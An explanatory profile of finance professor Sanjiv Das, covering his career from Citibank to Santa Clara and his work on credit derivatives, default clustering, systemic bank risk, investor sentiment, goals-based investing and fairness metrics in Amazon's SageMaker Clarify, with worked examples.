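# Sanjiv Das: his career in finance and data science, and his work on fairness in machine learning

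## Who is Sanjiv Das, and how did he move from banking to a chair at Santa Clara?

Sanjiv Ranjan Das holds the William and Janice Terry chair in finance and data science at the Leavey School of Business, which is part of Santa Clara University in California's Silicon Valley. He also works part-time at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, as an Amazon Scholar, a role for academics who keep their university posts. Earlier, he trained as an accountant in India and spent six years working at a bank.

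His research began with derivatives and credit risk. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a borrower's default. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower fails to pay what they owe. He has since moved much of his work into machine learning, which uses computer methods that learn from past data to predict or decide, instead of following hand-written rules.

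Sanjiv Das is a finance professor who also works on fairness in machine learning, and lending connects the two subjects. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay can train a model on the records of earlier applicants. If loan officers rejected some groups more readily than others, the model can learn to do the same. In *Publications*, Das lists a 2021 paper on fairness measures for machine learning in finance and a 2023 review of algorithmic fairness, along with about three decades of work on derivatives, defaults, portfolios and banking networks.

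### From Bombay to Citibank

Das went to school in Bombay (now Mumbai) and earned a Bachelor of Commerce in accounting and economics at Sydenham College, part of the University of Bombay. In 1982 he came first among 13,563 candidates in the university's commerce examinations. He also qualified as a cost and works accountant, a specialist in what it costs an organisation to make its products, and won a gold medal in financial management in the 1983 qualifying examinations. He then took an MBA at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, where he finished first in a class of 165 in 1984.

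He then joined Citibank and worked in its derivatives business in the Asia-Pacific region, rising to vice-president, a middle rank in a bank. In *Academic Life*, a collection of his essays and notes, Das (2025) says he spent six years in banking, which fits the gap between his MBA and the doctoral fellowship he took up at New York University in 1990. He also tells younger academics in the collection that they are lucky not to be trapped in banking, "or even worse, central banking", where people cannot take the risks that researchers take.

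He earned two finance degrees from New York University, an M.Phil. and then, in 1994, a Ph.D. His thesis won the university's prize for the best dissertation in the graduating class.

### Harvard, Berkeley and a second degree

He went from New York to Harvard Business School. Biographies disagree about his rank there. Santa Clara University's *Das, Sanjiv* (2014), a faculty page, describes him as a former associate professor at both Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, while the university's *Sanjiv Das*, a page for its online degrees, calls him a former "professor" at both. But Das (1995) signed a paper on credit derivatives in the spring 1995 issue of the *Journal of Derivatives* as an assistant professor at Harvard, the normal entry rank for someone a year out of a doctorate. Most likely he started as an assistant professor and rose to associate, and the online page probably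 uses "professor" loosely to cover every rank. The biography on Das's own website mentions "faculty appointments" but no ranks.

Das's appointment at Berkeley was probably a visiting one, although the short biographies make it look like a permanent post between Harvard and Santa Clara. He was on sabbatical on the west coast at the time, and in 2018 he told colleagues that he had held only three full-time jobs, one in industry and two in universities. Those were apparently at Citibank, Harvard and Santa Clara. The dates are consistent with this, as he received his doctorate in 1994, then spent five years in Boston and a year at Berkeley before starting at Santa Clara in 2000.

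At Harvard, Das got advice from a senior colleague, Robert Merton, that stayed with him. Merton had worked out in 1974 how to value a company's debt with the mathematics of options, and he later shared a Nobel prize in economics. A journal had invited Das to revise and resubmit the second paper he ever wrote, but the referees had criticized it at great length, so he asked Merton what to do. Merton told him to write the paper he wanted to write, not the one that would get published, and to send it to a different journal. Das did, and the paper is now among his most cited, although the journal was not a top one.

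He spent the sabbatical earning a master's degree in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, which was unusual for a working finance professor. Das says he thought ideas from the field would have applications in finance. Theoretical computer science is the study of what procedures can solve a problem and how much time and memory they need. Das singles out randomized algorithms, which make random choices as they run. Either their answer or their running time is a little uncertain, but they are often much faster or simpler than algorithms that make no random choices. A closely related method in finance is Monte Carlo pricing, in which a computer draws thousands of random paths for, say, a share price, works out what a derivative would pay on each path, and averages the results.

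In his website biography, Das jokes that he now applies his skill with randomized algorithms "earnestly" to his editorial work. The joke is about how journals choose papers. He also jokes that he has turned down many offers from *Mad* magazine to publish his research.

After his master's degree, Das published papers on running financial calculations across several processors in 2006 and 2009, and one on measuring investors' mood from internet message boards in 2007. It is hard to say how much of this work came from the degree. Das, who had been a theorist on the east coast, gives a lot of the credit to Silicon Valley and doubts that he would have ended up in data science anywhere else.

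The degree affected his choice of employer. Berkeley's finance group offered him a post, and several companies offered him much more money. He wanted to keep working in computer science as well as finance, but he learned that work outside finance would not count at Berkeley. He assumed that companies would tell him the same and did not ask. Santa Clara told him he could work in any area, so he turned down Berkeley and joined Santa Clara. He gave this account to a Santa Clara audience almost two decades later, and it naturally favors the university. But his publications support it, since after 2000 they expand into venture capital, text analysis, systemic risk and, eventually, bias.

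### The chair and its changing name

An endowed chair is a professorship funded wholly or partly by a donor's gift, and it usually brings the holder money for research. Santa Clara University reserves the Terry chair for a full professor in its business school, and James Koch, of the management department, held it from 2006 to 2012, according to the university's register, *Endowed Professorships*. Das had it by April 2014. (The School of Engineering has a separate chair of the same name, which the roboticist Christopher Kitts holds.) Das's endowment covers new research, travel and other expenses, according to *Visionary Data Wrangler*, a university profile from about 2016.

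The donors' names have stayed in Das's title, but the subject after them has changed twice. On the April 2014 faculty page, the text gives his title as Professor of Finance, while the heading reads "Finance and Business Analytics". Someone may well have updated only the heading. The longer title was in ordinary use by the time of the 2016 profile. The present one, Finance and Data Science, appears on *Sanjiv R. Das*, an author page at the trade publication Risk.net. That page mentions a 2016 book edition, so it dates from that year or later.

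Das co-founded the Leavey School's programme in business analytics, the use of data and statistical models to make business decisions. The programme was still new at the time of the profile, and he argued then that the amount of data was growing much faster than the number of people who could make sense of it. His students practised on real cases, some analysing police and crime statistics for the San Jose mayor's office and others working with the charity United Way on what local communities needed.

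### In the classroom

In 2007, when Das was chair of the finance department, Santa Clara Magazine's *Honoring teaching and scholarship* described him as one of the business school's best and most challenging teachers. Daniel Ostrov, a mathematician who teaches a course on mathematical finance with him, told the magazine in 2019 that Das had overhauled it twice. They had designed the course around Octave, a programming language for numerical work. Das moved it to R, a language popular with statisticians, and later to Python, after he discovered that language. When he writes papers, he invites his co-authors to work together in one room for marathon sessions, while most academics would divide up the sections and write them separately.

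He now teaches natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with human language. Students may use generative AI as much as they like, even in exams, which require them to write a lot of code. Das thinks it would be paradoxical to forbid the tools the course is about, as long as he also teaches the theory and trains students to read research papers and build their own systems. He uses the tools to prepare the course too. Problem sets that a model wrote unaided disappointed him, but those he developed by going back and forth with it were better than the ones he used to write alone. He has also joined the volunteers who maintain Jupyter AI, an extension that adds language models to JupyterLab, software in which many scientists write and run their code.

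### Posts past and present

The short biographies of Das share most of their wording and few are dated, so it is easy to mistake an old job for a current one. But they give a rising total of his articles, which puts them in order: over eighty in April 2014, over ninety at Risk.net, over 100 on the online-degree page, over 120 in Columbia Business School's *Sanjiv Das* and over 130 in his present biography. Read in that order, they give a rough history of his work outside the classroom.

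| Body | Earlier role | In his present biography |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Investment Management* | Senior editor by April 2014 | Senior founding editor |
| *Journal of Financial Data Science* (first volume 2019) | Advisory board by the time of the "over 100" biography | Advisory board |
| *Management Science* | Associate editor in the "over 100" and "over 120" biographies | Not named |
| *Journal of Derivatives* | Co-editor in April 2014 and still in 2016 or later | Not named |
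| *Journal of Financial Services Research* | Co-editor in 2016 or later | Not named |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Research fellow in 2004; senior fellow in April 2014 and still in 2016 or later | Not named |

Das's fellowship was at the Center for Financial Research of the FDIC, the American agency that insures bank deposits. His current biography doesn't name *Management Science*, but he may still have a role there, since the biography also mentions editorial positions at other journals without listing them. The FDIC fellowship is more likely to have ended, because his older biographies routinely included it and the recent ones don't.

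Das has received three university-wide awards from Santa Clara. In 2007 he won the Award for Recent Achievement in Scholarship, for work from the previous five years, and in 2012 the award for sustained excellence in scholarship, which requires at least ten years on the faculty. He also received the Faculty Senate Professor Award, for combined teaching, scholarship and service. It is open only to people with fifteen years of full-time service and comes with $2,500 and one fewer course to teach.

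Santa Clara University's *About the Professor Award* lists Das as the recipient of that last award for 2017, though other accounts often date it to 2018. The dates differ because a winner holds the title for the academic year after the announcement and then gives a talk at the next annual ceremony. Das gave his on 11 September 2018. In it he praised the freedoms of academic life, including the freedom to be bored, and went through the fields he had worked in, starting with stochastic processes (the mathematics of quantities that change at random) and derivatives. The most recent was "ethics and machine bias".

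## What did he contribute to finance, from derivatives to data science?

A company's bond can lose value because interest rates rise, which lowers bond prices generally, or because investors come to doubt that the company will pay. In the early 1990s traders had many derivatives for interest-rate risk but very few for default risk. Dealers had taken up the idea of these credit derivatives at an industry conference in 1992, and Bankers Trust, a New York bank, had begun selling some. Das worked out a way to price them in his 1995 paper.

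### Options on options

The credit risk option in that paper protects a bondholder against a rise in the company's credit spread, which is the extra yield investors demand over safe debt. The buyer and seller agree on a maximum spread. When the option expires, they calculate what the bond would be worth at that spread and the current riskless interest rate. If the bond's market price is lower, the seller pays the buyer the difference.

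Suppose the bond will pay 100 in three years, the riskless rate is 5% and the agreed spread is 1%. Discounting at 6% a year, continuously compounded, gives an agreed price of 83.53. If the company is in trouble and its actual spread has risen to 3%, the bond trades at 78.66, and the seller owes the difference of 4.87. If instead the company's spread is still 1% but the riskless rate has risen to 7%, the bond and the agreed price both fall to 78.66, so the seller owes nothing. The option covers credit risk and leaves interest rate risk with the bondholder.

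To value it, Das used Merton's 1974 theory of company debt. When the debt falls due, lenders receive the full amount or, if the company's assets are worth less, only the assets. A lender is therefore in the same position as someone who owns a safe bond and has sold a put option on the company's assets, which gives the buyer the right to sell them at a fixed price. So an option on the company's bond is an option on something that itself contains an option. Das calculated how far the assets must fall before the holder would exercise the option, and averaged the payoff over all the outcomes below that level. He then let interest rates vary too, and move together with the company's value.

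The 1995 model relies on the market value and volatility of the company's assets, which nobody can observe, so Das had to infer both from the share price. Das and Sundaram (2000), in *A Discrete-Time Approach to Arbitrage-Free Pricing of Credit Derivatives*, avoided this problem by leaving the assets out. They modelled the spread itself, which traders can work out from bond prices, and let it move alongside interest rates. But their model doesn't explain why a spread rises, whereas in the 1995 model it rises because the company's assets have shrunk.

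A pricing model must not let anyone make money without risk, and this condition determines the average drift of rates and spreads. In *A Direct Approach to Arbitrage-Free Pricing of Credit Derivatives* (1998), the working paper behind the article, Das and Sundaram showed that these drifts have a recursive form, so a computer can calculate each one from earlier results. The paper includes program code, which they offered only as pseudo-code but said would run without errors. They later wrote a textbook, *Derivatives: Principles and Practice*, published in 2010 and again in 2016.

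### Do companies fail together?

A bank with thousands of loans can survive one default, but it holds capital in case many borrowers default at once. In the mid-2000s, the standard credit models allowed for only one cause of such clusters: companies share the same economy. Given each company's current risk of default, the models treated the defaults themselves as independent, like separate coin tosses. They left out contagion, where one company's failure causes another's.

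Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested that assumption in *Common Failings*, with funding from an FDIC fellowship. The test is difficult because risk changes all the time. A rush of defaults in a recession is not evidence either way, because any sensible model predicts more defaults then.

Their solution was to change the clock. Each company has a default intensity, λ, which is the rate at which a model expects it to default given current conditions. They added up the intensities of all surviving companies and tracked the running total:

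U(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σ λᵢ(u) du

One unit of new time passes whenever U, the model's expected number of defaults so far, rises by one. This clock runs fast in a recession and slowly in a boom. If defaults are independent given the intensities, then on this clock they follow a Poisson process, which means they arrive at a constant average rate and past defaults carry no information about the next one. In periods that each contain, say, eight expected defaults, the actual counts should then have a mean and a variance of eight.

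The sample covered 2,770 American non-financial companies from January 1979 to October 2004, with 495 defaults. The intensities came from an earlier model by Duffie, Saita and Ke Wang with four inputs: the company's cushion of assets over debts, its recent share return, the short-term Treasury rate and the recent return on the S&P 500.

| Expected defaults per period | Number of periods | Average observed | Variance if independent | Variance observed |
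|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.12 | 2.04 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.20 | 4.04 | 5.83 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.25 | 6.04 | 10.37 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.33 | 8.04 | 14.93 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.39 | 10.03 | 20.07 |

The averages were about right, so the intensities were reasonably accurate. But the variances were too large, up to twice what independence allows, and the hypothesis failed at all five period lengths.

Shared economic conditions explain a large part of the clustering in defaults, but not all of it. On one measure of clustering, defaults were 11.5 standard deviations from independence in calendar time and 3.5 on the new clock.

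Das and his co-authors acknowledge that they tested the independence assumption and the accuracy of the intensities together. If the model behind the intensities lacks an important variable, defaults will cluster on the new clock even without contagion. They found one such variable, growth in industrial production, but adding it reduced the 3.5 standard deviations only to 3.25. Other missing variables could still explain the clustering.

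Later researchers have disagreed. In *Frailty Correlated Default* (2009), Duffie, Eckner and colleagues estimated that conventional methods understate extreme losses on test portfolios by a factor of about ten. But *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* used a modified version of the 2007 test and found no conflict with the standard assumption of conditional independence.

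Das later applied machine learning to credit risk, building models that use the text of company filings as well as the usual financial ratios. He developed several of them with colleagues at Amazon.

### A single number for the banking system

*Common Failings* left out financial companies. Banks have a problem of their own, because they lend to one another and one bank's trouble can spread through those links. In *Matrix Metrics* (2016), Das proposed a score for the whole system:

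S = √(CᵀEC)

C is a list of risk scores, one for each bank. E is a table with a 1 where two banks are linked or a bank is paired with itself, and a 0 everywhere else. The formula multiplies the two risk scores in each linked pair, adds up the results and takes the square root.

For example, if three banks have risk scores of 1, 1 and 2 and no links between them, the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the overall score is its square root, 2.45. If the first bank and the riskier third bank become linked, the sum gains 1 × 2 for each direction of the link, bringing it to 10, and the overall score rises to 3.16. A link between the two safer banks instead would raise the overall score only to 2.83.

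A regulator can also divide the score among the banks, since doubling every bank's risk doubles S. With the link to the third bank, the third bank accounts for 60% of the score, the first for 30% and the second for 10%. The first and second banks are equally risky on their own, but the first contributes three times as much to the score because of the banks it deals with.

The score is useful for comparing years or banks, but a value of 3.16 means little by itself because it isn't a probability or a sum of money. Its reliability depends on the regulator's information on links. The paper won first prize in a 2016 MIT competition for research on systemically important financial institutions, those whose failure could endanger the rest. Santa Clara University described the competition as MIT's first crowd-sourced contest.

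Das has since looked for evidence that links matter in practice. He studied American banks in the Great Depression with the economists Kris Mitchener and Angela Vossmeyer, and they found that information about the network improves predictions of which banks failed. Historical work like this needs data that hasn't been digitized, and in 2023 Das and two co-authors published a machine learning pipeline that turns handwritten and typewritten loan cards from the Depression into a dataset.

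### Reading the message boards

Das had been using machine learning well before that. During the dot-com boom, small investors argued about shares on Yahoo's message boards, and *Yahoo! for Amazon* (Das and Chen, 2001) presented a way to turn those arguments into an index of investors' mood. Das and Chen especially thanked Berkeley's computer science division, so his sabbatical there contributed to at least this project.

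The programs labelled each message as bullish, bearish or neutral, after training on messages that people had labelled by hand. One classifier learned how often each word appears in each class. For example, if "sell" makes up 10% of the words in bearish messages and a much smaller share in the other classes, a message containing "sell" is probably bearish. Another looked only at words within three places of an adjective or adverb, where writers tend to put the emphasis. A third gave more weight to words that separate the classes well, and a fourth looked for the training messages most similar to the new one. The classifiers then voted on the label. In the 2007 published version of *Yahoo! for Amazon*, the vote was about as accurate as a standard classifier but produced fewer false positives, which here are mainly bullish messages labelled bearish or the reverse.

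To build the index, the program counts a bullish message as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a bearish one as −1, and keeps a running total. Das (2014), in *Text and Context*, a monograph on text analysis in finance, reports that the algorithm labelled about two-thirds of messages correctly. This is not far below the rate at which the graduate students who checked it agreed with one another, about 72%. Many of the mistakes cancel out in the total, and the error in overall sentiment was between 5% and 15%.

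It was much less useful for making money. Across 35 technology shares, the average correlation between a share and its own sentiment index was 18.8%, ranging from 49.3% for Dell to −12.4% for Intuit. The correlation was 48.6% between an index combining all the messages and the index of the 35 shares. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, sector-wide sentiment predicted the level of the share index, though not individual shares. The published abstract reports only a "relationship" with index levels, trading volume and volatility. When Das compared the shapes of the charts over time, share prices usually moved one to two hours before sentiment did, so investors were probably reacting to prices that had already changed.

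Other researchers have still cited the paper often. *Details about Sanjiv Ranjan Das*, a page on the economics research database EconPapers, lists 299 citations to it and 270 to *Common Failings*, more than for any of his other work. Working on the paper also gave Das early practice in the machine learning routine of training on one set of labelled examples, testing on another and counting each type of error. Some fairness metrics use those same error counts, split by group.

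### When risk means missing a goal

Harry Markowitz founded standard portfolio theory in the 1950s and later shared a Nobel prize for it. In this theory, risk means volatility, or how much returns vary around their average. An investor picks the portfolio with the best expected return for a given volatility, but first has to say how much extra return would make up for more volatility. Hardly anyone can put a number on that. In practice, people tend to divide their money into mental accounts, perhaps one for retirement and one for a child's education, and take more risk with some than with others.

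In 2010 Das, Markowitz, Jonathan Scheid and Meir Statman, a specialist in investor behavior at Santa Clara, reconciled the two approaches. For each account, the investor names a threshold return and an acceptable chance of falling below it. Someone might accept a 5% chance of losing more than 10% in a year. If returns follow a normal distribution, this means that the expected return minus 1.645 times the volatility must be at least −10%. The portfolio with the highest expected return that meets this condition is also one that Markowitz's method would produce for some attitude to risk, so the investor can state a limit on losses instead of the measure of risk attitude that the older method needed. Combining several such accounts also gives an efficient portfolio, as long as the investor can freely bet against assets as well as buy them.

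From 2018 Das took the idea further with Daniel Ostrov, the mathematician who teaches with him, and two other co-authors, Anand Radhakrishnan and Deep Srivastav. In what they call goals-based wealth management, risk is simply the chance of missing the goal. Suppose an investor has 100 and needs 150 in ten years. If returns are lognormal, so that the logarithm of wealth follows a normal distribution, the chance of success is

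P = Φ( [(μ − σ²/2)T − ln(G/W)] / (σ√T) )

where W is current wealth, G the goal, T the number of years, μ the drift (the average growth rate), σ the volatility and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious portfolio with a drift of 4% and a volatility of 5% succeeds about 45% of the time. One with a drift of 6% and a volatility of 12% succeeds about 63% of the time. Most advisers would call the second portfolio riskier, but for this goal it is the safer choice.

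That is a good argument against judging a portfolio by volatility alone, but one weakness is that a narrow miss counts the same as a disaster. The more volatile portfolio has about an 8% chance of ending the decade below the original 100, compared with less than 1% for the cautious one.

The result's other weakness is its dependence on the drift. If the volatile portfolio also had a drift of 4%, its chance of success would be 42%, slightly lower than the cautious portfolio's. Drift is also very hard to measure. In a 2024 paper, Das and Ostrov concluded that it would take about 400 years of data to estimate a share's expected return with reasonable accuracy.

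The best portfolio also changes with the investor's wealth and the time left. If the investor has 135 after five years, the cautious portfolio has about a 79% chance of reaching 150 and the volatile one about 72%, so it makes sense to switch to the cautious one. An investor who still has only 100 should keep taking risks, because the chances are about 3% with the cautious portfolio and 30% with the volatile one. In a 2020 paper, Das and his co-authors used dynamic programming, which starts from the final year and works backwards to find the best portfolio for every year and level of wealth. They found that this method did better than target-date funds, which reduce risk as a set date approaches whether or not the investor is on track.

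Dynamic programming gets slow when there is more to keep track of than wealth and time. Das therefore turned to reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, here by investing in simulated markets. He introduced it to the problem in 2020 with Subir Varma, and in 2024 he and other co-authors applied it to investors with several goals. It did as well as dynamic programming after very little training. It cannot do better on problems that dynamic programming solves exactly, so it will be most valuable on problems too large for dynamic programming to solve that way.

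One of his current working papers applies meta-reinforcement learning, which generally means training a program on many different problems so it can quickly handle a new one. An adviser might then not have to train a separate program for each client. Another working paper, on pension plans, proposes measures to add to the funded ratio, which compares a plan's assets with the pensions it has promised. In 2025 he published a talk in honor of Markowitz that connects wealth management with pensions. He has also co-written a comparison of machine learning and older statistical methods for forecasting interest rates.

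### Fintech

Das's "The Future of FinTech" (2019) surveys financial technology, including its opportunities and pitfalls, and proposes a way to classify the field. At the same time, according to Santa Clara Magazine, he was working partly with Betterment, an online investment company, on models that would let people set up a personal portfolio without an adviser by asking questions in ordinary language. The project needed his work on both text and portfolios.

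He was also helping PayActiv, a Bay Area company that lets low-income workers draw their pay before payday for a flat fee of $5. The company had already processed more than $1 billion. The fee is proportionally higher for people who draw less, at 5% of a $100 advance compared with 1% of a $500 one.

Once a week he went to a research lab at the bank Credit Suisse with four graduate students in data analytics. One of their projects used virtual reality to show how banks depend on one another.

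## How did he come to work on fairness in machine learning at Amazon?

Das's earliest known work on fairness began in his graduate machine learning course. Subramaniam Vincent, an engineer and journalist at Santa Clara's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, suggested that the students look for bias in real data and try to correct it, and Das offered this as one option for the course project.

The course probably ran in spring 2018. In *On Ethics and Machine Learning*, Raicu, who watched the students present their results, dates it a year earlier. But Vincent and Green (2018), in *How Might Data Science Students Consider Ethics?*, date the presentations to 14 June 2018, and the students used software that its author demonstrated at a conference that year. Raicu's article also came out in summer 2018, so her date looks like a mistake.

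### Bias as a class project

Students could choose from three datasets. One contained about 11.8 million mortgage application records, which the US government publishes under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Another covered 1.3 million loans from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that backs lending to small companies. The third came from Broward County, Florida, where courts used the COMPAS program to score how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that the scores were unfair to black defendants.

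Eight groups, with about 35 of the 70 or more students, picked one of these. Three chose the small-business loans and soon found that the records had too little information about the applicants to look for bias. They did ordinary prediction projects instead, so only five of the class's 25 projects were on bias.

The students worked with Themis-ml, a free Python library by Niels Bantilan that measures bias and offers ways to reduce it. Its fairness metrics compare how a dataset or model treats different groups or individuals. One metric, mean difference, is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable outcomes. If 70% of white applicants and 50% of black applicants get a loan, the mean difference is 20 percentage points. Another metric, consistency, checks whether people with similar records get similar results. The library can also relabel the training data by changing some borderline rejections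 in the disadvantaged group to approvals and some borderline approvals in the other group to rejections. The model then learns from the altered records.

Das described the students' problem as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Race, age and gender played a large part in past decisions on loans and parole, he said, and models trained on those decisions repeat the bias. Removing those variables makes a model fairer but less accurate.

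Requiring a lender to approve equal shares of two groups can make its decisions less accurate. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for loans, and 70 in one group and 50 in the other would repay. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve only those people. If it had to approve 60 from each group, it would turn away ten people who would repay and lend to ten who wouldn't. That is 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, so accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%.

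Removing race from a model often improves fairness less than Das's summary suggests, because other variables, such as an address, can carry much of the same information. The students tried stronger corrections, hoping to make the models much fairer while losing little accuracy. In one COMPAS model, the mean difference fell substantially with very little loss of accuracy. On mortgages, relabelling reduced racial and ethnic bias without hurting accuracy, and the students also found a way to reduce bias that made predictions more accurate. Ka Yan Yeung, who worked on the mortgage data, said she had thought there was always a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

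Raicu suggests that the gain in accuracy was perhaps to be expected. Prejudice is opinion without a basis in fact, so removing it ought to improve predictions of who will repay a loan or commit another crime. That makes sense if the data record what borrowers and defendants later did. But HMDA data record whether the lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. An accurate model of those records predicts what loan officers decided, prejudice included, so removing the prejudice should make it less accurate. The gain on mortgages needs another explanation, which may just be chance. Vincent and Green don't say how large the gain was.

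Yeung also pointed out that banks rely on credit scores, which were missing from the mortgage data. Without those scores, a gap in approvals is weak evidence of lender bias, although credit scores may reflect bias too.

Das thought the five bias projects were among the better ones in the class, and he knew of no other machine learning course with a rigorous, statistical treatment of ethics. By 2019, according to Santa Clara Magazine, he was working on the ethics of machine learning with Raicu, the law professor Colleen Chien and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. He and his students were also building models to measure the effects of bias in areas such as hiring and bank lending, and looking for ways to remove bias from the data.

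### SageMaker Clarify

At Amazon, Das worked on the team that developed SageMaker Clarify, a cloud tool for measuring bias in data and models and explaining predictions. It launched in December 2020 as part of SageMaker, the service that Amazon's customers use to build, train and run machine learning models. Before then, according to *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a paper Das co-wrote, customers combined open-source packages, wrote their own code to test for bias at each stage, and collected screenshots by hand for their compliance teams.

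With Clarify, a customer picks the column that holds the outcome and the column that defines the groups, such as sex. Clarify can check the data before training and the model's predictions afterwards. It can also monitor a model in use and send an alert if a metric drifts outside a range the customer has set.

One of the basic checks on the data is the difference in positive proportions:

DPL = qₐ − q_d

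Here qₐ is the share of the advantaged group with the favorable outcome, and q_d is the same share for the disadvantaged group. After training, Clarify repeats the calculation using the model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. AWS's *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias* gives an example using 1994 census data, in which the favorable outcome is an income of at least $50,000 a year.

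| | In the data | In the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the favorable outcome | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Women with the favorable outcome | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Difference | 0.200 | 0.092 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Measured by the difference between the shares of men and women with high incomes, the model looks less than half as biased as the data. But it predicts high incomes for far fewer people of either sex, and measured by the ratio of those shares, it is slightly worse for women than the data. The model is more accurate for women (93.0%) than for men (81.5%), but guessing a low income for every woman would be right 88.6% of the time.

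Clarify offered 21 metrics when AWS published that example. The team had considered offering fewer to avoid overwhelming people, but decided that the right metric depends on the application. Customers asked which metric mattered for them. Hardt and colleagues concede that the question is hard and has no general answer, because nobody can remove every bias at once.

A model's predictions can also differ between groups that barely differ in its training data. Hardt and colleagues tested Clarify on 1,000 German credit applications, comparing foreign workers with everyone else. The two groups had almost the same rate of good credit in the data, but the trained model gave foreign workers favorable predictions only 73% as often as the others. The comparison is shaky because about 97% of the applicants were foreign workers. With roughly 30 people in the other group, a few different predictions could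 have changed the ratio a lot.

Clarify explains predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Suppose a model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 50% with no information about them, 70% with only their income, 60% with only their savings, and 90% with both. Income adds 20 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included after savings, so its contribution is the average, 25. By the same reasoning, savings contribute 15, and the two together account for the full 40-point increase. With 50 pieces of information, there would be about a quadrillion combinations, so Clarify approximates the Shapley values.

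In the first few months, 64% of the jobs that customers ran were for explanations and 36% were for bias. This may not mean that customers cared more about explanations, because Autopilot, an Amazon tool that builds models automatically, accounted for 54% of the explanation jobs. Without those, bias checks were slightly more common, assuming the figures cover the same period.

### Das's favorite metric

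A gap in approval rates can mislead when the groups apply for different things. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) addressed this problem in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, where they proposed using a metric called conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as standard evidence in European discrimination cases. Das came across their paper while reviewing the literature for Clarify. In Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*, he says the writing "just sucked me in" and that it was the only paper in his reading that was a delight. He calls CDD his favorite metric in Clarify. Russell later joined Amazon.

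The paper is mostly about law. European judges decide what counts as discrimination case by case, so Wachter and colleagues argue that no developer should fix a threshold in code and declare a system fair, but they want courts to use consistent statistics. The law restricts unequal treatment based on traits such as sex or race, and people who share such a trait are called a protected group. Judges have often asked whether a protected group makes up most of those who lose out. This works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. If British employers refused to hire men with beards, they would shut out practising Sikhs, but Sikhs would be only about 2% of the men they rejected.

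Demographic disparity avoids the problem by comparing two shares:

DD = (disadvantaged group's share of rejections) − (its share of acceptances)

To get CDD, one splits the applicants into subgroups, for example by the type of loan they applied for, calculates DD in each, and averages the results in proportion to the number of applicants:

CDD = (1/n) Σ nᵢ DDᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of applicants in subgroup i and n is the total. Wachter and colleagues credit the underlying idea to a 2013 paper by three computer scientists, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders. Their own proposal was to report the size of the disparity instead of a pass or a fail.

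The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Wachter and colleagues rework the figures for six departments. Women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones, a disparity of 0.14. Splitting the applicants by department gives a CDD of −0.02, which slightly favors women. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the separate groups. Das has said that almost every department admitted more women than men, but women had the higher admission rate in four of these six.

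The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of each group's applicants for loan A and 20% for loan B, but the groups apply for the two loans in different numbers.

| | Advantaged applicants | Accepted | Disadvantaged applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Loan B | 20 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 84 | 120 | 36 |

The disadvantaged group accounts for 84 of the 120 rejections and 36 of the 120 acceptances, so the overall disparity is 84/120 − 36/120 = 0.4. The group accounts for one-sixth of both the rejections and the acceptances for loan A, and five-sixths of both for loan B. The disparity is therefore zero for each loan, so CDD is 0.

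Das likes CDD partly because it can show that an apparent bias isn't one. But the loan example doesn't show that. Disadvantaged applicants may have preferred loan B, or the bank's staff may have steered them towards it and mentioned loan A only to the others. CDD is 0 either way, because it takes the choice of loan as given. An investigator who suspected steering would have to look at what staff offered to similar customers before they applied.

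So a lot depends on the variable used to split the applicants. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to the courts, along with the decision on how much disparity is too much, and they say that CDD cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal. In Clarify, however, the customer supplies the variable, so a lender that wanted to hide a gap could try several until one made the gap disappear. At the very least, anyone who reports a CDD should also report the overall disparity and explain why the variable is fair to use.

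Averaging can also hide bias, because a loan biased against a group cancels out one equally biased in its favor. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a subgroup separately when there is already good reason to suspect bias in it. They warn against testing every subgroup, since some will look biased by chance.

### Clarify in 2026

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it and AWS still maintains its security, but the company plans no new features, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. AWS moved Clarify and eight other SageMaker features to maintenance at the same time, according to Tarre (2026) in *AWS adds Claude Sonnet 5 as it trims older services*. AWS has not announced a shutdown date, and Clarify is not in AWS's *Services in Sunset*, a list of services being retired with entries as late as 29 September 2026.

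AWS now advises customers to calculate the bias metrics themselves, because the metrics are standard arithmetic on counts. That is true of CDD, which needed only eight numbers in the loan example. Customers mainly lose convenience, which was a large part of why AWS built Clarify.

### Other work at Amazon

Das has also published with Amazon colleagues on subjects other than fairness and explanation, often using text that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. In his list of publications, Das describes a 2021 paper on a financial language model that he and his co-authors trained on Wikipedia and SEC filings. The paper combines long documents with numbers and categories, such as a company's industry, so that a model can use them together. In another paper from that year, he and several of the Clarify team present FinLex, an algorithm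 that expands a few seed words into a longer list of related financial terms. Analysts can use such lists to score documents, for example by counting words that suggest risk.

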